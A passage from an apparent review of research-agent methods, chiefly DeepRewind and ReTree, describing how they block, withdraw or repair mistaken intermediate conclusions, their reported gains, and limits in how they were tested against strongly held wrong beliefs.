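*DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that decides whether to block an intermediate conclusion an agent is about to accept. The program records which sources support each claim and which later plans depend on it. GPT-4o predicts how far the conclusion would narrow the remaining hypotheses, how much conflicting evidence it would suppress and how much work undoing it would take. The program averages these predictions into a score from 0 to 1, multiplies the score by the estimated chance that later research would miss a contradiction, and blocks the conclusion if the result is too high.

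For instance, a conclusion that scores 0.8 and has a 50% chance of escaping contradiction by later research gets 0.4, which is above the limit of 0.35. If that chance were 25%, the result would be 0.2 and the agent could go ahead. When strong contrary evidence arrives after the agent has accepted a conclusion, the program withdraws the conclusion and any plans or draft text that depend on it, but keeps findings that have independent support.

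Later evidence invalidated 31.7% of the conclusions that the original GPT-4o agent accepted, compared with 13.1% of those it accepted with DeepRewind. DeepRewind uses the same test to decide which conclusions to withdraw, so the quality of the final reports is a better guide. Across four models and two benchmarks, DeepRewind raised the share of expected findings that appeared in the reports by an average of 3.6 percentage points. For GPT-4o on one benchmark, the share rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. The method increased running time by 14%.

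GPT-4o's predictions also depend on its own parametric knowledge. If that knowledge contains the same error as the agent's, GPT-4o may predict no contradiction where one exists. Abaskohi and colleagues did not check its predictions directly, because the benchmarks don't record what should have happened after each decision.

The third method, ReTree (Yang, Guo and colleagues, *Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory*, 2026), lets an agent stop only after it has searched at least once and the evidence supports the particular thing the question asks for. This rule is meant to prevent the agent from answering from memory. It only delays an unsupported answer, though, because the program prompts the agent to answer anyway when it reaches the limit of eight searches.

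ReTree also corrects mistakes it finds during a search. For example, an agent might read that Alice runs a company and then look up the country where she was born. If a better source shows that Bob runs the company, ReTree returns to the point where Alice's name entered the search, corrects it, and removes everything that followed. It made such repairs in about 10% to 18% of runs.

With the small model Qwen3-8B, ReTree answered 44.0% of 2,149 questions correctly, compared with 30.1% for an agent that kept its full search history. A version that replaced wrong facts but kept the conclusions that depended on them scored 40.4%, so repairing those conclusions added only 3.6 points. The repair took 10% to 13% more tokens. Yang and colleagues did not test the stopping rule separately. The other agents also had to search at least once.

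### Tests against strong beliefs

Most of these experiments don't show what happens when a model begins with a firm but mistaken memory.

| Method | Step it changes | Closest test of a strong belief |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Choice of words in the answer | Questions selected because the model strongly favoured a remembered answer |
| EchoSpec | Queries, stopping and answering | Rewritten passages, without a measure of belief |
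| Search-native pretraining | Queries and reading | Facts that the models only slightly favoured |
| Counterfactual replay | Every decision in the search | Edited passages, without a measure of belief |
| HypoSearch | Choice of direction | Ordinary benchmarks |
| DeepRewind | Accepting and withdrawing conclusions | Starting beliefs assigned by the researchers |
| ReTree | Stopping and revising | Ordinary benchmarks |

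FIDES's advantage over ordinary decoding reached 20 points on the questions where the document changed the model's first prediction most, about twice its advantage where the document changed it least. But the test always counted the document's answer as correct, so it could only show whether the model followed the document, not whether it would reject a bad one.

In the pretraining study, the models typically favoured the true value over the false one by odds of less than 1.5 to 1 before they saw any evidence, so they had little belief to overcome. In DeepRewind's hardest test, the share of later-invalidated conclusions fell from 46.4% to 20.2%, but the agent started from the alternative that the model itself ranked least plausible of five, which is nearly the opposite of a strong prior.

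Researchers could instead test each method on firmly held wrong answers paired with correcting documents, and on firmly held correct answers paired with false documents. This would measure $f_1$ and $f_0$ separately and show whether the method had improved the model's judgement or only changed how readily it accepts what a document says.
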